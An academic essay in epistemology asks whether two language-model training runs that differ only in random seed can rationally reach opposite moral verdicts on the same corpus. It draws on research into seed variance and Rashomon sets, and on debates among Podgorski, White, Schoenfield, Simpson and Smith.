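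To adapt one of Podgorski's cases to the stamps, suppose that a widow, a vicar and a solicitor have each written a letter about promises to the dead. No single letter is important enough to require a reader to reconsider the question, but any two together are. The widow's and vicar's letters, added to what the reader already knows, support the view that the sale is wrong, while the widow's and solicitor's support the view that it is permissible. One reader gets the widow's and vicar's letters on Monday and concludes that the sale is wrong. When the solicitor's letter comes a month later, she reasonably doesn't reconsider. Another reader gets the widow's and solicitor's letters on Monday, concludes that the sale is permissible, and gets the vicar's letter a month later. The two readers now have the same three letters but disagree about the sale.

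Podgorski can say that the three letters together support only one attitude, for everyone, and still call both readers rational. This form of permissivism is unusually close to its opponents' view, because it rejects only the rule that a rational belief must always fit one's total evidence. People who think of rationality as an ideal, free of human limits on time and attention, will want to keep that rule, and Podgorski does not claim to have an argument that would persuade them.

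But the two readers are rational because they are saving effort, and that excuse does not fit training. A training algorithm adjusts the weights after every batch and does not set any evidence aside as too minor to consider. The order of the data affects the result through the arithmetic of the updates. Dynamic permissivism is easier to apply when a finished model answers a prompt, because the reply draws on only some of what the weights contain. If Run A's reply draws mainly on sermons and Run B's on court rulings, each might respond well to what it has taken into account. But a user can ask both models to set out the considerations on each side at length before they answer. Podgorski accepts that dynamic permissivism leaves comparatively little room for rational disagreement among academics who have examined a question thoroughly, and it would leave little for two models that had done the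 same.

Conservatism, an older way to let history matter, is the view that already believing something can make it rational to go on believing it. Its defenders argue that it spares people from constantly changing their minds, and some use it to answer scepticism. If Run A came to judge such sales wrong early in training and Run B came to judge them permissible, each might be entitled to keep its view even after both had been through the entire corpus. Podgorski, who finds conservatism plausible, mentions the standard complaints that it seems to let people make a belief rational merely by forming it, and that it lets them favour a belief because it is their own.

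Conservatism also doesn't fit the toy model, where the most recent text counts most, because a conservative learner would be slower to give up what it learned first. Real networks may show both effects, since LeDoux proposes that order influences a feature most while the network is still forming it. But even if early text shapes a network permanently, that doesn't by itself justify keeping the resulting belief.

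### Evidence presented and evidence possessed

Order doesn't make the runs' evidence different, at least not directly. A better reason to doubt that they have the same evidence is that an agent may not possess everything it was presented with. A juror who dozed through the defence lacks evidence that the others in the courtroom have. Similarly, a training run passes over hundreds of billions of tokens, and the finished model cannot recite most of them. Two runs may retain different parts of the same sermon.

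A small difference in what the two runs retain could lead them to different verdicts. Suppose the evidence both runs retained puts the odds that the sale is wrong at 4 to 3. The corpus also contains a sermon that triples those odds and a solicitor's letter that cuts them to a third. Run A retained the sermon but not the letter, so its odds are 4 to 1, a credence of 0.80. Run B retained the letter but not the sermon, so its odds are 4 to 9, a credence of 0.31. Both reasoned perfectly from the same prior. A defender of uniqueness can call both rational, because each credence is the only one that fits that run's evidence.

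A user could test this explanation by giving each run the document it lacks. With these figures, both runs should move to 0.57. A run that had already taken the document into account should hardly move, unless the user's choice to show it was informative.

A model can also retain information from a document but fail to use it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* discusses experiments in which researchers trained models on facts that link a name to a description, then asked about them in reverse. For example, a model might learn that Ida Marsh restored the harbour clock but be unable to say who restored it. Models did better when the fact was in the prompt. A model that fails the reversed question may still have the information, but in a form it can't use to answer that question. If evidence has to be accessible to count, two runs could contain the same information and still have different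 evidence. A run's evidence would even change with the wording of the question.

How much this matters depends on whether forgotten evidence still counts. If a man reads a careful report that a bridge is unsafe, then forgets the report but keeps the belief, many philosophers think his belief can still be justified. This suggests that evidence he can no longer produce still counts in some way. Training is similar on a much larger scale, since a text may permanently change a model's weights even when no prompt could make the model reproduce its words. If such evidence still counts, the two runs are closer to having the same evidence than a test of their recall would suggest. If it doesn't, many of their answers have very little evidence behind them.

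Weatherson (2020), in *Memory, belief and time*, argues that an agent's present state does not settle what evidence she has. The example is a variant of Frank Arntzenius's Shangri La story, in which a coin toss decides whether a traveller arrives through the mountains or by sea. If she comes by sea, the guardians replace her memories with false ones of the mountains. A traveller who did come through the mountains can't tell that she did from how things now seem to her. Weatherson holds that facts about the past can still be evidence that she has retained and can reason from. So inspecting the finished weights might not settle what evidence a run has. But the view is about retained evidence, so a sermon that left no mark on Run B's weights would not count as part of its evidence.

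In a broader sense, "evidence" also includes the explanations a thinker is aware of. Suppose two doctors read the same chart, which records a fever and a headache, but only one has heard of a rare tick-borne illness that can cause both. She should be a little less confident than her colleague that the patient has flu. Similarly, if the order of the data leads Run A but not Run B to pick up the idea that a promise lapses when the person it was made to dies, the runs have different evidence in this broader sense, even though they were trained on the same files. Order would then have affected what evidence each run had, but the principle that order should not affect what a given body of evidence supports would still hold.

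Researchers can at least investigate whether the two runs differ in what they retained or are aware of, by probing the models or by putting the missing text or idea into the prompt. If the verdicts still differ, those differences don't explain the disagreement, which is again a problem for anyone who wants to call both runs rational and keep uniqueness.

### When intuitions count as evidence

Many people would say that their best reason for thinking it wrong to sell the stamps is that it simply seems wrong. If such intuitions are evidence, and the sale seems wrong to Run A but not to Run B, then the runs have different evidence no matter how well they have retained the corpus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes Peter van Inwagen's version of this idea, in which a person may have an insight that she cannot pass on to someone who disagrees, even by telling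 him about it. Michael Huemer similarly holds that one's own experiences count for more as evidence than other people's.

It is unclear what would count as an intuition in a language model. One candidate is a leaning present in the network before it writes out any reasoning. But training produces that leaning, so counting both the corpus and the leaning as evidence risks counting the corpus twice. And if the leaning is the same thing as the verdict, each verdict becomes evidence for itself. Intuitions about similar cases are more promising. If Run A has the intuition that publishing a dead friend's private letters is wrong, and Run B does not, that bears on the stamps without being a verdict about them. But the difference over the letters may also be due to the seed.

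Feldman replies to van Inwagen that both sides have private evidence. In his example, two people with equally good eyesight look out at a quad. One seems to see the dean there and the other seems to see nobody. Each is reasonable until they tell each other what they saw. Both should then become much less sure, even though neither can show the other her visual experience. This reply concerns people who have learned that they disagree. Run A and Run B, as described so far, have no information about each other, so the reply leaves the intuition defence intact for them.

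The drawback of this defence is that hardly any two thinkers would ever share their evidence. People who disagree about a moral question nearly always have different intuitions about it or a closely related one. If every such difference is a difference in evidence, almost no moral disagreement could be a counterexample to uniqueness, but uniqueness would also rarely imply that anyone in a moral disagreement is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already describes people in equally good positions to judge a question as rare, if not an idealisation. Two training runs on one corpus come about as close to sharing evidence as any two thinkers could, and on this view even they don't share it.

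Counting private intuitions as evidence would also undercut one of the main arguments for uniqueness. Dogramaci and Horowitz defended uniqueness on the ground that people can rely on a rational stranger to report what they themselves would have concluded from the same evidence. But a perfectly rational stranger with different intuitions may read the same file and still reach the opposite conclusion.

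## Whether a seed supplies a standard of reasoning or only noise

Suppose Run A and Run B do share their evidence. Most permissivists can then defend both runs only if the two weigh that evidence by different epistemic standards. (Jackson is an exception, because she thinks the evidence alone can leave a verdict open.) The seed itself is not a standard, since nothing about the number 7 favours keeping promises. But it might steer training towards one regular way of weighing moral considerations rather than another, much as a coin toss might decide which of two schools a child attends when the schools teach different ways of weighing evidence. Or the seed might only make a model's answers vary at random. In that case neither verdict comes from a standard, and an appeal to standards defends neither run.

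### How small a difference is enough

A new seed changes the starting weights throughout the network, but far smaller changes have almost the same effect. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained image classifiers in groups of 100, varying one source of chance within each group and fixing the others. When only the starting weights varied, two classifiers disagreed on about 10.7% of the test images on average. When every seed was the same, they still disagreed on about 10.5%. The only remaining variation came from a library of basic operations that runs faster by letting its results vary slightly. In one test, the results of a single operation varied by 0.003%.

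They then changed one weight in a copy of the network by the smallest amount the computer could record. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%, though both ended at about 90%. Repeating this with other weights produced nearly as much variation between networks as all the other sources of chance combined.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the remaining chance. They copied a network partway through training, nudged one copy, and trained both with identical random choices. Nudging a single weight early in training led the copies to different solutions, but the same nudge later did not. They counted two solutions as different if blending the finished networks' weights produced a network that made many more errors than either. Pretrained networks were far more stable than untrained ones,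 although more pretraining made some language models less stable. Summers and Dinneen found a longer period of sensitivity, with nearly full variation even when chance was introduced only after 50 of 500 passes. But in their experiment, the random variation then continued until the end of training.

So if Run B had used the same seed as Run A, it might still have ended at 0.31 because of a tiny error in a multiplication. A small cause can have a large and orderly effect, as when a missed bus leads to a friendship that changes how somebody thinks about loyalty. The verdict therefore isn't necessarily noise, even though it looks like it. To find out whether a run has a standard, we have to look at the finished model.

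### Agreement between language models from different seeds

The *PolyPythias* models of van der Wal and colleagues have between 14 million and 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size, including the original runs. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, when the models had just begun to give non-random answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. With four equally common options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about five questions in eight.

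The runs were otherwise much alike. At each size, accuracy varied little between seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose error had spiked during training. The models' internal representations also stayed similar when probed for grammar, sentiment and topic. Different answers despite similar representations suggest noise more than different standards of reasoning, though a difference in moral reasoning would probably not show up in how a model represents grammar. Scores on tests of gender bias varied widely between seeds, but the researchers suspect that the tests are unreliable, so the variation may not reflect a difference in values.

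Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of these seeds at each size. Instead of looking at chosen answers, they compared all the probabilities that two models assign to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(s) × log(p(s) ÷ q(s))

where p and q are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over every possible next token s. It is 0 if the models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

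Training had four phases:

| Training steps | What the models were learning | Distance between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost nothing; all tokens about equally likely | steady |
| 16 to 256 | how common each word is | falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | how to use the surrounding text | rises sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | how to use it better | falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

The smallest models ended about as far apart as they began. Yet every model's error fell throughout, so during the third phase the runs got better at predicting text while growing less alike.

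Models trained from different seeds agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They diverged on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they differed more on rare words after training than before. A question about a dead brother's stamps probably depends more on what a model has learned from rare material than on how it handles function words.

In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained variants of a model with 1.7 billion weights, changing the starting weights, the data order or the part of the data used. The variants' output distributions differed, but grew more similar over training. If that trend continues up to the largest systems, most effects of the seed could become very small. However, an average over all tokens can converge while answers to a few obscure questions stay far apart.

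### Differences in kind and lasting habits

Some differences between seeds are differences in kind. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of seeds to train small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others had not. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

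They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its top layers at random 80 times and retrained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the material, the runs split into two clusters. One scored near zero because its runs never learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more, at least as well as guessing. A model three times as large always learned the format from the same mix, but its runs also split into two clusters when the share of questions was low enough. Runs of a very large model could therefore still split on a subject that their corpus seldom covers, such as promises to the dead.

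This is the closest these experiments come to showing two ways of reasoning from the same data. If a hundred runs gave credences about the stamps that clustered around 0.80 and 0.31, with few in between, that would suggest the runs were following two different rules, whereas a single cluster around 0.55 would suggest noise. But in Zhao's experiments, the runs in one cluster had failed to learn something. The difficulty for the permissivist is that the same might be true of one of the two clusters of moral verdicts.

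Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases in language models. One is anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer towards it. For example, a model allocates more of a budget after a prompt asks whether it will allocate over 74%. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three different seeds each. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Still, each model's biases, averaged over the three seeds, correlated moderately with those of its original fine-tuned version, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data between the models, the pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the data.

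Pretraining therefore seems to leave lasting habits of judgment, and an epistemic standard would have to be something like that. But the two pretrained models differ in corpus and design as well as in seed, so comparing them cannot show what a pretraining seed contributes. A habit can also be lasting but unreasonable, as anchoring is. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence that the pretraining run matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they found that which prompts a safety-trained model refuses depended more on its pretraining run than on its data.

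No published study seems to have compared moral verdicts across complete pretraining runs that differ only in seed. Yu and colleagues traced moral concepts in base models, but they compared model families that differ in training data and design.

### Why equal error is not equal rationality

A permissivist might try a shortcut. Run A and Run B learned from the same text and predict it about equally well, so perhaps neither has a better claim to be rational than the other. Machine learning has a term for such models. The Rashomon set is

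{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is a small tolerance. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Some researchers describe the members in terms that a permissivist would welcome. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), they trained 50 medical-image classifiers for each combination of dataset and design, differing only in the starting weights of the last layer, and treated those that fitted the data equally well as equally plausible.

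Two runs can have nearly the same average error and still perform very differently on one subject. Suppose that one token in ten million bears on promises to the dead, and that Run B's error on each of those tokens is higher than Run A's by 5, an enormous amount. This raises Run B's average error by only 0.0000005. Almost any tolerance would admit both runs, even if Run B had learned almost nothing about promises to the dead.

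The error measures how well a model predicts text. If most writers in a corpus condemn a harmless custom, a model lowers its error by predicting condemnation, whether or not the custom is wrong. Two models could predict text equally well and still differ greatly in how well they weigh reasons.

Average test scores can hide large differences between models, as D'Amour (2021) describes in *Revisiting Rashomon*. With 39 colleagues, D'Amour trained several versions of each of a range of systems, usually changing only the starting weights. The versions scored almost the same on ordinary tests. On stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or medical images from another type of camera, their scores sometimes varied ten times as much. The researchers call this underspecification because the training criterion leaves important behaviour to chance. Doing worse with a new camera does not give a diagnostic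 system an alternative standard of diagnosis.

Models can give the same answer for different reasons. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks in which only one source of chance varied. Networks that gave the same answer often relied on different features of the input. In the stamp case, a third run could likewise agree with Run A for quite different reasons, for instance because it gives weight to historic collections and none to the promise. The study also found that varying the starting weights tended to produce fewer near-best networks than varying the data order, but more disagreement among them. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how much its members disagree.

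Any tolerance is also somewhat arbitrary, like the exact borders of a permissible range, which Forrester asked permissivists to explain. Apicella and colleagues repeat their analysis at ten tolerances rather than relying on one.

The Rashomon set gives permissivists some support by showing that data and a training criterion together can leave an answer open. A defender of uniqueness can accept this and reply that a rational model would then be unsure. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, suggest a better way to use the idea. They class the seed as an arbitrary choice, unlike choices developers make on purpose or by convention. They also let any list of performance measures define the set, each with its own tolerance, so one could add measures of good reasoning.

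### Tests for a standard

The easiest test is to reword the case. If Run A has a standard for judging promises, it should reach the same verdict whether the woman or a neighbour tells the story. Verdicts can change under rewording even when the seed stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found that verdicts on everyday dilemmas flipped in 7.5% of cases after small edits and in 24.3% after a change in point of view, so a comparison of seeds has to subtract this variation first. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Zhang, 2026) found that emotional material with no bearing on the case shifted verdicts by over 30%. If a difference between seeds disappears when such material is added, the seeds have not supplied different standards.

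Coherence across related questions is more revealing. A rule that promises bind until the other person releases you applies to stamps, private letters and a promise to somebody who has lost her memory. If a seed leads a run to learn this rule, all three verdicts should change together from run to run. If the seed only adds noise, each verdict should vary separately. Suppose that 60% of runs call the stamp sale wrong and 50% call it wrong to publish a dead friend's letters. The two possibilities might then look like this:

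| Verdicts on stamps and letters | Share of runs if the seed adds noise | Share of runs if one rule governs both |
|---|---|---|
| wrong, wrong | 30% | 50% |
| wrong, permissible | 30% | 10% |
| permissible, wrong | 20% | 0% |
| permissible, permissible | 20% | 40% |

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) compared 60,000 runs of image classifiers trained with different seeds. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Among all pairs of the 10,000 test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. Runs that did unusually well on half of the images did little or no better than average on the rest, so these seeds produced noise.

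Jordan's result held only for networks that were trained for long enough and tested on the kind of images they had learned from. When the test images came from a different source, some runs really were better than others. Moral questions seldom resemble the text around them in a corpus, so the result may not carry over to them.

Reflection tests whether a verdict depends on an oversight. A researcher could ask each run to list the considerations for and against the sale, then show it the other run's list and ask again. If both move to about 0.55, at least one had probably missed something. If they stay apart, and each accepts the other's points but weighs them differently, that is much better evidence of two standards. It isn't decisive, because a model may produce reasons to fit a verdict it has already reached. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that explicit deliberation made verdicts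 only slightly more stable.

Small models may disagree because they lack capacity, so it matters whether a disagreement persists with scale. Fehlauer and colleagues observed slow convergence in larger models, and the larger model that Zhao and colleagues studied learned the format every time. Both results suggest that some effects of the seed are signs of immaturity. A disagreement that survived in much larger models trained on much more data would be harder to dismiss as noise. If it disappeared, that would be weaker evidence that it had been only noise, because large models could all converge on the same mistake.

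A run could pass all these tests and still reason badly. For example, a model might give less weight to a promise if the person who received it was poor, and do so in every wording, across all related cases, after reflection and at every scale. This would be a standard in the sense of a settled method, but hardly a reasonable one. A subjective Bayesian who accepts any coherent prior would have to allow it. Other permissivists need a further argument that the run's method is reasonable, which experiments on seeds can't provide.

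### An experiment on moral verdicts

The missing study would need perhaps twenty pretraining runs on one corpus. Some runs should vary only the data order and others only the starting weights, so that researchers could separate the two effects. A few should repeat the same seed exactly, to show how much variation comes from the hardware. Every base model should then get the same post-training, repeated with several seeds, on material that none of the models had written.

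The models must also be large enough for their verdicts to be worth comparing. The *PolyPythias* models did no better than guessing on the harder multiple-choice tests, so their verdicts about promises would mean little. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a more suitable set of ten models, each with 7 billion weights and a different seed. Its developers have not released the checkpoints.

The questions should include contested cases like the stamps, easy ones on which all runs ought to agree, and factual questions of similar difficulty. If runs gave different answers as often about obscure facts, the disagreement over the stamps would need no special explanation. Each question should come in many wordings. If one run's credence has a standard deviation of 0.15 across wordings, its average over 25 wordings has a standard error of 0.15 ÷ √25 = 0.03, so a gap of 0.49 between two runs is far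 too large to be due to wording. The researchers could then look for clusters of credences and for verdicts that change together across runs.

### Runs as samples from one posterior

On a rival reading, even a coherent difference between seeds is a sampling effect. If we set a network's weights at random many times and keep only the networks that fit the training data, the share that compute a function f is the Bayesian posterior probability of f, with the random weights as the prior. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated this probability for a range of network designs and datasets and compared it with the chance that ordinary training arrives at f. The two were close, though they differed slightly depending on the training settings. Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, showed that averaging the outputs of independently trained networks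 is exact Bayesian averaging, but with a prior learned from the data. A strict Bayesian would object that a prior should not depend on the data.

If each run is roughly one draw from a posterior, the credence that the corpus supports is an average over all the functions that training might have found:

P(wrong given corpus) = Σ P(wrong given f) × P(f given corpus)

Suppose that ten runs are each certain, six that the sale is wrong and four that it is permissible, so their average credence that it is wrong is 0.6. Relative to that credence, the expected squared error is 0.40 for certainty that the sale is wrong, 0.60 for certainty that it is permissible, and 0.24 for a credence of 0.6. All ten runs are overconfident, because each assigns certainty to one possibility when the evidence leaves both open. On the same reading, Run A's 0.80 and Run B's 0.31 are two contributions to an average, and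 the average of these two alone is 0.555.

Averaging over runs favors uniqueness, because it gives one credence for the corpus and explains why individual runs deviate from it. A permissivist might object that Run A can't average over runs it has no access to. But a single model could represent the same uncertainty, and ideal training would produce a credence of 0.6 with every seed.

Image classifiers provide some support. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that sets of 100 networks were nearly calibrated. Roughly speaking, among the cases in which 60% of the networks chose a given label, that label was correct about 60% of the time. It follows that disagreement between runs measures error. If a fraction q of runs choose one of two labels, and that label is correct with probability q, then a run picked at random is mistaken with probability

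q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which is also the probability that two such runs disagree. For q = 0.6, both are 0.48. Nobody thinks that the 39.3% of networks that misread Jordan's second image were applying another reasonable standard of what the picture showed.

It is much less clear that we can trust the figure of 0.6 for the stamps. Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that sets of networks become less calibrated the more their members disagree, even on familiar data. We can check calibration on new material only by comparing the answers with correct labels, and contested moral questions have no agreed labels. Averaging can also mislead. D'Amour points out that averaging contradictory causal models that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right answer. A share of six in ten is also a rough estimate, with a standard error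 of about 0.15.

The tests for a standard also cannot rule out the posterior reading. Suppose six runs consistently apply the rule that a promise binds until the promisee releases the promisor, and four consistently apply the rule that a promise binds only while somebody has an interest in it. The verdicts within each run are consistent with one another, as they would be if each run had its own standard. But a defender of uniqueness can treat the two rules as hypotheses about morality and say that a rational agent would divide its credence between them. The permissivist will answer that an agent needs a standard before it can decide how to divide its credence, and that giving every run an equal vote is only one such standard.

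The posterior also depends on the network's design. Mingard attributes the success of large networks mainly to a strong bias that makes random weights far more likely to produce some functions than others. With a different design, the same corpus might lead three runs in ten, rather than six, to say "wrong". So the reading supports a single credence only for runs that share a design, as Run A and Run B do. A permissivist could accept that their disagreement is noise and still hold that two networks with different designs might rationally disagree after training on the same corpus.

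## Whether a verdict decided by chance can be kept

Suppose Run A has a settled and reasonable way of weighing promises against other considerations. It would probably still have weighed them differently if the developer had typed 8 instead of 7. If a user explained this to Run A in a prompt, could Run A rationally go on believing that the sale is wrong?

### White's pills

Roger White's objection to permissivism involves a person who has no evidence about some claim, for example that a sealed box contains a coin. Someone offers her two pills, one that would make her believe the box contains a coin and one that would make her believe it doesn't. She can't tell them apart, takes one at random, and comes to believe the box contains a coin. If she remembers the pills, she ought to suspend judgment, because she knows her belief is as likely to be false as true.

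White compares her to someone, such as a juror, who has weighed plenty of evidence and thinks it permits both belief and disbelief. If careful reasoning could rationally have led to either conclusion, something other than the evidence determined which one the juror reached. White doubts that such reasoning is a better way to reach the truth than taking a pill.

The juror might answer that her own epistemic standards settled it. White then asks where she got them. A student might absorb one set of standards if she went to MIT and another if she went to Berkeley. Both sets are rational, but they lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Tossing a coin to choose between the universities seems no better than the pills as a way of finding the truth.

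The seed does for Run A what the coin does for the student. Applied to the stamps, the argument is:

1. The corpus permits both the belief that the sale is wrong and the belief that it is permissible.
2. Which of these beliefs a run ends up with therefore depends on its seed.
3. The seed has no connection with whether the sale is wrong.
4. So a run's verdict is no more likely to be true than false.
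5. An agent that knows this about one of its beliefs cannot rationally keep it.

White rejects the first claim because he thinks one can always keep a rational belief after learning what one's evidence supports. If the corpus permitted Run A's belief, Run A could keep that belief after learning that the corpus also permits the opposite one. According to the rest of the argument, Run A can't keep it, so White concludes that the corpus does not permit both beliefs.

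Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, applies the problem to a bet. Somebody has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and judges that 0.2 would be just as rational. She can make a bet that returns double her stake if the claim is true. With a credence of 0.6, she expects to gain 20 cents on every dollar, but with a credence of 0.2 she would expect to lose 60. Simpson finds it hard to see how she can decide, since both recommendations come from her own judgments about what is rational. This seems a little too strong, because her actual credence is 0.6, even if she thinks 0.2 would be just as rational. But she would still be betting on the basis of a credence that she considers no better than one that would lead her to decline the bet.

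### Judging from within one's own standards

Schoenfield holds that a rational agent can see its own verdict as better than a coin toss. On her account, as Simpson and Smith describe it, part of having a set of epistemic standards is being confident that they lead to high credences in truths and low credences in falsehoods, and being more confident of this than for any rival set. The agent can still call a rival set rational, because standards can be good enough to be rational without being the most accurate. Run A could therefore say that Run B's verdict is rational but probably mistaken.

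This fits Horowitz's point that, from Run A's point of view, its own credence has higher expected accuracy than Run B's, so the seed was good luck. White's pill-taker can't say anything similar, because she has neither evidence nor a way of weighing it that supports her belief.

However, Run B will also think that it was the lucky one. A pill that installed a complete set of standards would likewise leave its user confident in them. Schoenfield accepts that agents can't defend their standards from any independent position, and calls it an inescapable fact of epistemic life that people judge their own standards to be the best. If she is right, Run A has no special fault in judging its own standards the best. But any coherent run, even one with terrible standards, could defend itself in this way.

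Simpson objects that if Run A has to judge everything by its own standards, it has to judge Run B's standards by them too, and by them Run B's standards produce less accurate beliefs. People normally criticise a thinker for using a less accurate method when a better one is available, so it is unclear why Run A should call Run B's method permissible. Smith reports a related objection from David Christensen. Someone who thinks that another person's belief is a rational response to their shared evidence, but less accurate than her own, seems to be claiming some way of reaching the truth other than responding rationally to evidence. Smith adds that if a person's standards always come out best when judged by those same standards, she has no way to discover that they are bad.

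Simpson grants that Schoenfield's position is not contradictory. It answers the charge that a permissivist must see her own belief as a coin toss, but it makes her tolerance of other people's beliefs hard to explain. Ru Ye and Jonathan Weisberg describe the original difficulty as an internal instability. According to Simpson, appealing to standards alone only moves that instability from beliefs to standards.

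### Abilities and commitments

Simpson's own solution is that standards work better for some minds than for others, so an agent can have a reason to use its own standards while thinking the rival standards equally good. Two fictional detectives, Veronica Mars and Nancy Drew, review the same evidence about two suspects, X and Y. Mars thinks it 70% likely that X did it, and Drew thinks it 70% likely that Y did. Mars is very good at noticing when witnesses are insincere, so she assesses each statement separately. Drew is poor at that but excellent at seeing what story a large and varied body of evidence supports, so she assesses the statements together. Each has a long record of getting such cases right by her own method.

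Mars can say that her method is the most accurate for her and that Drew's is the most accurate for Drew. This gives her a good reason not to switch, without implying that Drew is doing anything wrong. She also doesn't have to see her belief as an accident, because her abilities are part of who she is.

Simpson compares standards to software and abilities to hardware. The comparison works less well for two training runs, because both networks have the same design and could run on the same machines. Run A's abilities are stored in the same weights as its standards, and the seed influenced all of them. This needn't defeat the reply, since nobody chooses her own talent for spotting liars either. A run could have become good at noticing when a letter-writer is making excuses and learned to rely on that skill. But Simpson requires an agent to have some reason to think both that the disagreement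 comes from different abilities and standards and that its own standards are the best ones for it to use. Run A has no reason to think either unless somebody has tested it. If the tests showed that both runs had the same strengths, this defence would not apply to them.

According to Smith's summary of Laura Callahan's view, when evidence is murky a person can commit to being, for example, a more cautious or a more trusting thinker, and this commitment gives her an extra reason to think that way. Someone who has committed to caution can then prefer her own approach because she chose it, even if someone else may rationally choose differently.

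A run may be unable to make such a commitment. During training, the network never chooses among ways of weighing evidence. A finished model can write that it will give weight to what the dead wanted, and this may affect the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters. The developer could put the sentence into every prompt, but then the commitment is more plausibly the developer's. The commitment would also come too late, because Run A had a credence of 0.80 before anyone asked it to commit.

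Callahan's view also has a difficulty even when applied only to people, because deciding to be more trusting does not make witnesses more honest. A commitment may explain why a person isn't being capricious when she sticks to one approach, but it does not obviously answer the worry that her belief is no more likely to be true than its opposite.

### Permissive cases that the participants can't recognise

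All these replies try to show that an agent can keep its belief while accepting that the opposite belief is equally rational. Smith, in *Unacknowledged Permissivism*, gives up that aim but remains a permissivist. Smith thinks permissive cases exist but are always unacknowledged, meaning neither party believes the other's attitude is rational. The parties may never have heard of each other, or they may know they disagree but not see how the other could be rational.

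Smith accepts the principle behind White's objection and states it as a rule that agents should not hold an attitude on the basis of some evidence while believing that an incompatible attitude is rational on the same evidence. Permissivism would be self-defeating if it allowed agents to break this rule, but Smith thinks it never does. Run A may believe that the sale is wrong, and Run B may believe that it is permissible, as long as neither recognises the other's belief as rational. Once Run A recognises that Run B's belief is rational, it comes under pressure to change its mind.

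White objected that learning what one's evidence supports should never make a rational belief irrational. Smith answers that learning this adds to the agent's evidence, so her total evidence may now support something else. Beliefs are also often rational only while the believer is ignorant of something. Someone in a windowless kitchen may rationally believe her weather app when it shows no rain, until she walks into the living room and sees rain through the window. The ignorance can even concern mathematics. Mathematicians rationally suspended judgment on Fermat's Last Theorem for about 350 years, but only because nobody had proved it.

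Smith argues that even if the participants in a permissive case can't recognise it, an observer with different evidence can, so there can still be grounds for believing that such cases exist. For example, Ann and Beth might rationally disagree on the same evidence. Charlie has their evidence, further evidence about the disputed claim, and evidence that theirs is a permissive case. He can judge both of them rational without breaking the rule, because his belief rests on different evidence. A developer who has studied fifty other runs could be in Charlie's position. But if the developer gave Run A the results, Run A would no longer be in a permissive case.

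The rule is open to question. Smith supports it by comparing it to a widely accepted principle, that one should not use a method of reasoning while expecting another to be more accurate. The weaker form of that principle allows ties, so a person who thinks two methods are equally accurate may use either. To rule out ties between beliefs, Smith needs the stronger form, which requires a person to expect their own method to be more accurate than every rival. A permissivist like Jackson, who believes in ties without tiebreakers, has no reason to accept the stronger form.

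Smith writes that one way to be rational in a permissive case is to fail to recognise that it is permissive. This has the awkward consequence that a run could keep its verdict by giving little attention to the merits of the other, while a more perceptive run would have to give its verdict up.

### Luck in evidence and luck in standards

Titelbaum and Kopec reject an earlier step in the argument. They accept that luck can determine an agent's standards, but deny that this makes its verdicts no better than chance.

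They begin with a kind of luck that White accepts. White learned that Hume was born in 1711 by opening a random book and reading wherever a finger landed, and finds nothing unsettling about getting evidence by chance. Similarly, Late's revised forecast is no worse as evidence if Late heard it only because a noisy neighbour kept Late awake. Even if uniqueness is true, then, chance has a large influence on what rational people believe, because it affects what evidence they get.

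White argues, on Titelbaum and Kopec's reconstruction, that luck in standards is worse than luck in evidence. Evidence usually supports the truth, so someone who acquires evidence by luck will probably still reach a true conclusion. But if the same evidence permits both conclusions, we would expect about half of all rational inquirers to reach each, and only half of them would be right.

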